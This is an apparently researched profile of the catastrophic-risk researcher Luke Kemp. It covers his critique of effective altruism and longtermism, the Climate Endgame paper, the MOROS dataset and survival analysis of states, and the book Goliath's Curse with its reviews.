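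Kemp told Jones and Klemperer (2022), in *Effective Altruism, Longtermism, and democracy*, that he first became involved in effective altruism in Australia in 2017, when he was already interested in catastrophic risk and in how people could reason better. But when he criticised the movement's central texts, he found its members defensive and too deferential to the writers of those texts, and he drifted away. At the end of 2018, around the time he joined CSER, he felt "more or less forced" to return, because effective altruists were the main funders of research on catastrophic risk and their way of thinking dominated the field.

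His own centre depended less on them than this might suggest. The Templeton World Charity Foundation, which is not an effective altruist body, funded the programme that employed him. In 2019 CSER was recruiting for posts funded by Templeton, the Isaac Newton Trust and the Grantham Foundation. Even so, researchers in a small field may hesitate to offend its largest funder if they might need a grant or a job later.

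Cremer and Kemp published their criticism in December 2021 as *Democratising Risk*. They called the field's most influential strand the techno-utopian approach and traced it to three beliefs. Transhumanism is the hope that technology will let people greatly improve their bodies and minds. Total utilitarianism is the view that the best outcome is the one with the largest sum of well-being, so a future with far more happy people is far better. Strong longtermism is the view that the most important feature of what people do now is its effect on the distant future.

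Cremer and Kemp objected first to the definition of existential risk. Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who did most to establish the field, counted both extinction and the permanent loss of humanity's potential as existential catastrophes. The second category included a future in which people survive but never reach technological maturity. On this definition, a peaceful society that lasted for a million years with modest technology could count as a catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp thought many people would reject this judgement, and that researchers should separate the study of how humanity might die out from the question of which futures are worth having.

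Their objections to method had much in common with Kemp's work on geoengineering. The usual approach lists hazards, such as asteroids and engineered viruses, and estimates the probability of each. Tang and Kemp argued that this leaves out how vulnerable and exposed societies are, and how small failures spread from one system to another. The usual approach also treats hazards as separate, even though the same institutions may be driving several of them.

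Cremer and Kemp also feared that the approach could justify extreme measures. Bostrom has estimated that the future could hold at least 10 million billion human lives. Reducing the risk of extinction by one in a million would save 10 billion of them on average, more than the number of people alive today. Almost any sacrifice seems acceptable to save that many lives, but the calculation depends on guesses that nobody can test.

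They wanted the field to draw on a wider range of people and disciplines, and to give the public a say in its policy recommendations. When Cremer announced the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, she also asked the movement to rely less on a few rich donors, make funding decisions more openly, protect whistleblowers and pay for criticism of its ideas. She wrote that they had lost friends and collaborators in disputes over whether to publish, partly because of fears about funding.

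Kemp went further in 2022, after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of effective altruism's largest donors. Kemp told Jones and Klemperer that the movement was largely "a form of long-range regulatory capture", in which billionaires fund the academics whose ideas suit them and help those ideas reach government. But he also said that the movement had perhaps done more good than harm so far, and that he used the charity evaluator GiveWell himself.

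### What effective altruists replied

Some readers on the forum thought the paper attacked too much at once and asserted problems it should have demonstrated. Others welcomed it, and in 2022 the movement held a contest with $100,000 in prizes for criticism of its work. The contest met one of Cremer's requests, though the same people stayed in charge of the money.

Longtermists can also answer the charge of utopianism by pointing to the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020). Ord used a definition close to Bostrom's but left open what humanity's potential consists of. He wanted people to secure their survival first, then take a long time to decide together what future to pursue. He based the case for preventing extinction on duties to past and present generations as well as on the value of the future. He also considered advanced AI the greatest risk of the next century, so "techno-utopian"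 does not fit his outlook well. Cremer and Kemp can reply that Ord still sees technology as the way to humanity's best future, even if he fears it for now.

Other effective altruists argued that the case for their work doesn't need longtermism. In a world of 8 billion people, a 1 per cent chance of extinction this century amounts, on average, to 80 million deaths, and most governments would spend heavily to prevent that. This is a good defence of the work, but it also supports Cremer and Kemp's proposal to separate the study of extinction from longtermist ethics.

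Kemp overstated his case in 2022 when he said that longtermists "only think about individual hazards". Ord had discussed risk factors, such as war between great powers, which make many other dangers worse. In 2018 CSER researchers had proposed classifying catastrophes by the critical systems they damage and the ways they spread. Cremer and Kemp's objection applies better to the lists of probabilities that guided much of the movement's spending, in which climate change ranked far below AI. Effective altruists defend that ranking partly on the grounds that governments and companies already spend vast sums on climate change, so an extra dollar may achieve more elsewhere.

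Kemp's claims about money are the hardest to settle. He argued that the movement turned to longtermism partly because it suited donors from the technology industry. But Bostrom was writing about existential risk by 2002, long before most of that money arrived. Ideas also influenced donors, since by Kemp's own account effective altruists persuaded Bankman-Fried to seek a fortune so that he could give it away. Donors may still have decided which ideas flourished, which would be enough to support Kemp's argument.

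He also described the movement's efforts to place its experts close to government as a threat to democracy. But CSER also briefed ministers' officials and members of Parliament, and Kemp had advised the UN alongside researchers from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed. His complaint is more convincing if it concerns who pays for such advice and whether the public can see it, rather than the fact that experts seek influence.

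### Moratoriums and the calls to pause AI

Kemp told Jones and Klemperer that longtermists believed technological progress was impossible to stop. He said they thought people could fund research into aligning AI (making it pursue the goals its designers intend), but "we can't impose moratoriums on developing it". He added that a leading longtermist who campaigned for moratoriums on facial recognition and lethal autonomous weapons would not have won billionaires' support.

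This was a largely fair description of the community in 2022. That December Katja Grace, an AI researcher close to the movement, argued in an essay called *Let's think about slowing down AI* that people worried about extinction had given this option too little thought.

Many of them soon reconsidered. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which works on existential risk and shares a co-founder with CSER, called for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. If companies refused, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. That September the Effective Altruism Forum held a debate on pausing AI. Opponents feared that a pause would help less careful developers catch up, or that progress would jump when it ended. People can raise these practical objections without believing that technology is unstoppable. Longtermism therefore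 does not rule out a moratorium, and some of its supporters came to think that it required one.

The institute's finances also count against Kemp's claim about billionaires. The institute had campaigned against lethal autonomous weapons since 2015, and in 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave it cryptocurrency worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

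## How did he come to study catastrophe and collapse, with whom, and what did they find?

Kemp's foresight post at CSER required him to anticipate human extinction, which has never happened. Other hominids and many other species have died out, but he thought that people now face different kinds of threats. He told CSER in 2020 that the nearest analogues were collapses of large, complex systems, either biological, such as mass extinctions, or social, such as the fall of past societies.

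Around the time he moved to Cambridge, Kemp read *Against the Grain* by James C. Scott, a political scientist who argued that early states did little for most people's freedom or well-being. The book overturned some of Kemp's assumptions about human nature, according to *Humanity's Endgame*, a profile of him in the magazine Noema (Wismayer, 2025).

In *Goliath's Curse*, Kemp (2025) argued that the modern world is "simply an intensification of the past" in its use of energy, its crowding and its hierarchy. The average European now uses about 230,000 calories of energy a day, including fuel and electricity, compared with about 4,000 for an ice-age hunter-gatherer. But wheat, rice and maize still supply about two thirds of the world's food energy, and states rule almost all habitable land.

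Past collapses can help explain why governments are fragile, since rulers in any period can mishandle a drought or lose the loyalty of their soldiers. They are less useful for judging the consequences of a modern collapse, and cannot be used to estimate the probability of extinction, because they were regional, people who left a failing city could often farm elsewhere, and no premodern collapse came close to ending the species. Trade also makes the modern world different, since ships can bring grain to a region where the harvest has failed, but a banking crisis can spread across continents within weeks.

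### Climate Endgame

Kemp used both analogues in his best-known paper on catastrophe, *Climate Endgame*, published in PNAS, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences. In it, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) asked whether climate change could cause worldwide societal collapse or even human extinction. Four of Kemp's ten co-authors, Timothy Lenton, Johan Rockström, Hans Joachim Schellnhuber and Will Steffen, studied the Earth as a single system. Marten Scheffer and Chi Xu are ecologists, Goodwin Gibbins is a climate physicist, Kristie Ebi is a public health researcher and Timothy Kohler is an archaeologist. Joanna Depledge studies climate negotiations, Kemp's original subject.

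They called the topic "dangerously underexplored". Part of their evidence came from a text-mining study that Kemp also co-wrote. The researchers used software to count how often reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research, mentioned each level of warming. The results suggested that warming of at least 3°C received less coverage than its likelihood warranted. Kemp and his colleagues blamed the Paris targets, which had drawn research towards 1.5 and 2°C, and a culture among scientists of avoiding alarmism. Studies of how one crisis sets off another are also harder to do.

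The paper described several ways warming could lead to catastrophe. Hunger, extreme weather and insect-borne diseases could kill many people directly. Warming could provoke another disaster, such as a war between states. It could also strain many systems at once. For example, a failed harvest could raise food prices and lead governments to ban exports, spreading the shortage. Finally, a hotter world might be unable to recover from a nuclear war. Tang and Kemp had found the same kind of latent risk in geoengineering.

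According to the paper, about 30 million people live in places where the average annual temperature is above 29°C, and around 2 billion could by 2070 in a scenario with fairly high emissions and fast population growth. In its figures for the four largest maize-growing regions, the yearly chance of production losses above 10 per cent rises from 7 per cent at 2°C of warming to 86 per cent at 4°C.

Kemp and his co-authors argued that governments have more reason to study the worst cases when nobody knows the odds. They did not estimate how likely a catastrophe was. They suggested the minimax rule, which ranks policies by their worst outcomes. The rule does not use probabilities, so people who use it must first agree on which worst cases are plausible.

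They also proposed measurable definitions. They defined a global catastrophe as an event that kills a quarter of the world's people, about 2 billion today, and severely disrupts systems such as food supply. They admitted that this threshold was partly arbitrary. They set aside the usual definition of existential risk as too ambiguous, much as Cremer and Kemp had the year before.

Their research agenda had four parts: the long-term behaviour of a very hot Earth, how warming could cause mass death, the fragility of societies, and "integrated catastrophe assessments" that would combine all three with other global dangers. They asked the IPCC for a special report on catastrophic climate change. The IPCC has since chosen cities as the subject of the only special report in its current cycle.

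Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr and Justin Ritchie objected in a letter to PNAS that people should neither understate nor overstate catastrophic climate risks. They argued that climate research already relied too heavily on implausibly high emissions. They also warned that apocalyptic forecasts could encourage rash and coercive policies, as fears of overpopulation had done. Kemp and his co-authors replied that catastrophic climate risks were neglected, plausible and safe to study.

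The disagreement about whether catastrophe is neglected is partly about what counts as studying it. Researchers often model how a high-emissions scenario would affect crops or rivers, but they less often study whether those effects would lead to famine or war. Kemp and colleagues cited a review of 2,143 papers on climate and health, in which only 189 (9 per cent) had a dedicated discussion of more extreme effects or of risks such as conflict and mass migration.

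The critics have a stronger case about the figure of 2 billion people. It is based on warming of 2.8°C by about 2070, but in 2025 the UN Environment Programme projected that current policies would lead to that much warming only around the end of the century. Extreme heat is still possible with lower emissions, because the climate may be more sensitive to carbon dioxide than the best estimate suggests, and thawing ground or burning forests could release more of it.

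### A database of dead states

The paper called for care in drawing lessons from premodern societies, and Kemp had already begun collecting data for a broader comparison. He extended an earlier list of 42 ancient empires for a BBC article in February 2019. That summer Nathaniel Cooke, a visiting researcher, "contributed substantially" to what CSER called Kemp's "Rise and Fall" database.

That database was probably a forerunner of the one Kemp later named after Moros, the Greek god of doom. In *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, Kemp (2024) credited Oscar Rousham, not Cooke, with helping him compile the first version. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports university research in the field, paid for Rousham's work.

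MOROS gives start and end dates for more than 440 states between 3100 BCE and 2021. Kemp defined a state as a set of central institutions that imposes rules on the people of a territory and takes resources from them by force. He and Rousham merged three surveys of empires, an encyclopedia, a database of modern wars and Seshat, a large databank of world history. They then checked most of the entries against other literature and added 22 states, mainly from specialist works on China and Korea.

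They excluded city-states, and also 30 polities because it was unclear whether they were states or when they had begun and ended. These included the Maya and Rapa Nui (Easter Island), two of the most familiar cases in popular books on collapse. The exclusions make the data cleaner, but statistics from MOROS don't cover some of the examples readers are most likely to have in mind.

A state's end date in MOROS may also mark something much smaller than a collapse, such as a coup that installed a new Chinese dynasty or the change from Roman Republic to Roman Empire. Kemp called the dataset provisional and wanted later versions to separate collapses from changes of ruler and to record why each state ended.

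### Do states age?

In *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), Scheffer, van Nes, Kemp, Kohler, Lenton and Xu used MOROS to ask whether states become more likely to end as they grow older. They used survival analysis, which doctors use to study deaths and engineers use to study machine failures. It measures the risk of ending at each age among only the states that have reached that age. If 200 states reach the age of 150 and two of them end within the next year, the risk at that age is 1 per cent.

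A study of the 42 empires on the earlier list had found no effect of age, so an empire in its 200th year was as likely to end that year as one in its 20th. Even a constant risk of 0.5 per cent a year would end half of them within about 140 years.

The larger study found a different pattern in 324 premodern states from MOROS and 291 polities from Seshat. The risk rose steeply for about two centuries after a state formed, then levelled off. Ageing is much harsher for humans, whose risk of death doubles every six or seven years, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023). Because the risk for states stops rising, a few can last for millennia. Resilience's headline, *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024), is therefore misleading, since a 200-year-old state is in no more danger than a 400-year-old one.

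Scheffer and colleagues suggested that states lose resilience as they damage their environment, become more complex and unequal, and take more from their people. According to the university, Kohler argued that droughts and similar disasters are often "just triggers" whose effect depends on a society's internal condition.

The Pueblo farmers of what is now the south-western United States provide some support for this. Their society went through crises around 700, 890, 1145 and 1285. These were 195 years apart on average, but three intervals are too few to establish a 200-year rhythm. Resilience reported that each recovery was slower than the one before, and slow recovery is a common warning sign in complex systems.

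The survival analysis itself cannot identify a cause, because the data contain dates but no explanations. It also cannot show that societies collapse more often with age, since many of the endings it counted were only changes of dynasty. Historians probably know less about states that lasted a few years than about those that lasted centuries. If many short-lived states are missing from the data, young states will look safer than they were, which could account for some of the rise in risk with age.

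The levelling off is also ambiguous. If some states are fragile from the start and others sturdy, the fragile ones fall early and leave a sturdier group, so the average risk may stop rising even if every surviving state is still getting weaker.

All the cases were premodern, since researchers need to know when a state ended to measure how long it lasted. Scheffer said in a University of Exeter press release that modern societies could not expect to be "immune to the mechanisms" that had brought down earlier ones, a reasonable warning that the study did not test.

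### Goliath's Curse

Kemp spent about seven years on *Goliath's Curse*, including his 2023–24 fellowship at Notre Dame. According to NDIAS, his project there was about how states have tried to understand, track and control their citizens. Control is also central to the book. Kemp avoids the word "civilisation" because it implies good conduct, and calls societies such as ancient Rome "Goliaths" after the giant David killed with a stone. A Goliath is a collection of hierarchies in which some people dominate others to control energy and labour. It includes a state's government as well as the power of rich over poor, masters over slaves and men over women.

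Kemp argued that three conditions, which he called "Goliath fuel", allow such hierarchies to grow. The first is a resource that people can easily see, steal and store, such as grain. The second is a weapon that a small group can monopolise, such as bronze weapons when metal and the skill to work it were scarce. The third is "caged land", which people cannot easily leave because of deserts, seas or hostile neighbours.

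The "curse" is that the same hierarchies weaken their societies. In Wismayer's summary, members of the elite compete for status by taking more from everyone else. Inequality and violence increase until there is a rebellion or an outside shock, such as a drought. The rulers then handle it badly because they care most about keeping their position.

Cahokia, a city near the Mississippi River, is one of Kemp's main examples. Farmers in the area took up maize around 900 CE, and between 1050 and 1100 Cahokia grew to 10,000–15,000 people, with earthen pyramids around a large plaza. One mound held 272 burials, many of them human sacrifices. One grave contained 53 women, nearly all aged 15 to 25. Two men were buried in luxury at the top, one with a blanket of 20,000 shell beads.

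A few decades later, people abandoned a farming complex that had supplied the city with grain, and a defensive wall went up around the centre. The population halved within 50 years, and the site was empty just over a century after that.

Cahokia fits Kemp's theory in several ways. Maize was easy to store and seize, a priestly elite emerged before the decline, and geography did not stop people from leaving rulers they disliked. But archaeologists have also blamed drought and flooding for the decline. Kemp's theory allows either to be the trigger, so it is difficult to refute with a single case.

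A stronger test would compare unequal societies that survived a shock with similar ones that did not. Almost all early states were unequal, including the Byzantine Empire, which lasted more than a thousand years, so inequality alone cannot explain why some fell sooner. MOROS does not yet record causes, so the book's claim about inequality depends more on comparing individual cases than on the statistics of state lifespans.

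Kemp also argued that collapse often helped ordinary people. Most surviving records come from the elite, who had the most to lose. After Egypt's Old Kingdom fell, a governor named Ankhtifi had his tomb inscribed with a story of people so hungry that they ate their children. Archaeologists have found little evidence of mass starvation from that time, and the tombs of commoners became richer and more numerous.

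His modern example is Somalia, whose dictatorship fell in 1991. A decade later, maternal deaths had fallen by 30 per cent and infant mortality by 24 per cent, though school enrolment and literacy had worsened. Kemp concluded that the country was "better off stateless". The figures show that life without a central government could eventually be better than life under a brutal one, but comparing the years before and after leaves out the famine of the early 1990s, which killed more than 200,000 people during a civil war.

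He expected a modern collapse to be much worse. Today's states have nuclear weapons, and most people live in cities and cannot simply return to farming. Wismayer reported that Kemp considered "self-termination" the most likely fate of global society. His proposals included using juries of randomly chosen citizens for major decisions, making companies and states pay for the damage they cause, and limiting personal wealth to $10 million.

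### What reviewers made of it

Publishers Weekly called *Goliath's Curse* a "brilliant and unnerving debut". In the New York Times Book Review, Ed Simon compared it to the economist Thomas Piketty "filtered through Mad Max: Fury Road". Penguin Random House uses that line to advertise the book, but a longer extract on Book Marks shows that Simon also found the prose sometimes dry and the remedies too general. Another reviewer quoted there noted Kemp's admission that the first section relies heavily on educated guesswork, and found the middle section firmer but thought that the thesis later began "to fray badly".

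Two specialists whose work Kemp drew on also praised the book. Penguin quotes the historian Walter Scheidel, who said he had always hoped someone would write such a book, and the archaeologist Eric Cline, who called it brilliant. Publishers choose endorsements to sell books, so these show that some scholars of the ancient world respect Kemp, but they are not an independent check of his evidence.

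Wismayer was sympathetic and thought Kemp's search for common patterns set him apart from writers who relied on a few dramatic cases. But he told Kemp that his proposals were beginning to sound like a "Rousseauvian fever-dream", after the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau, who contrasted natural human goodness with the corruption of society. Kemp answered that he did not want a return to hunting and gathering, which would require several planets.

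The most useful criticism came from Chris Smaje, a writer on small-scale farming who shares much of Kemp's outlook. In *Remember David* (2026), which Resilience republished that November, he praised the book's historical depth and its distrust of stories about progress, but thought Kemp gave grain too much credit for creating states. Rulers can tax land or people without seeing a harvest, and potatoes did not help the Irish escape the state in the 19th century. Smaje argued that productive crops mattered more because they let many people live close together.

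He also accused Kemp of sometimes idealising hunter-gatherers. Kemp relied partly on a survey of almost 3,000 Stone Age skeletons from more than 400 sites, in which anthropologists identified only one case of mass violence. This is good evidence against constant large-scale war but weaker evidence about murder or feuds, and small, mobile groups left few graves to examine.

Smaje's broadest objection was that Kemp treated politics almost entirely as calculation, with rulers as bandits and subjects looking for a way out. Some of Kemp's collaborators had given belief a larger role. *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies*, a 2021 paper by Scheffer, Kohler and others, proposed that people may keep an old order going because they have invested in its rituals or because their neighbours still support it. Change can come quickly once trust in that order breaks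 down. This would help explain why people sometimes stay in unequal societies when they are free to leave.

Ted Trainer, a long-time advocate of simpler living, accepted most of Kemp's history but complained in *'Goliath's Curse'* (2026) that Kemp had failed to identify "the path we urgently need to take". Kemp did propose reforms, but his confidence in citizens' juries can exceed the evidence. He told Wismayer that 100 randomly chosen Americans would "almost certainly" have refused to test the first atomic bomb in 1945. In a Gallup poll that August, 85 per cent of Americans approved of using the bomb on Japanese cities. Jurors who had first heard physicists discuss the risk of igniting the atmosphere might have decided differently, but nobody can be almost certain that they would have refused the test.

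### His current work

According to NDIAS, Kemp has been affiliated with Darwin College, Cambridge, as well as CSER. By late 2025 he was working on another book, about the evolution of mass surveillance, continuing the subject of his Notre Dame project. In *Goliath's Curse* he had already described a possible "Silicon Goliath", a future in which rulers use advanced algorithms to crush democracy and freedom. He told Wismayer that the new research was "in many ways even more depressing" than the study of collapse.
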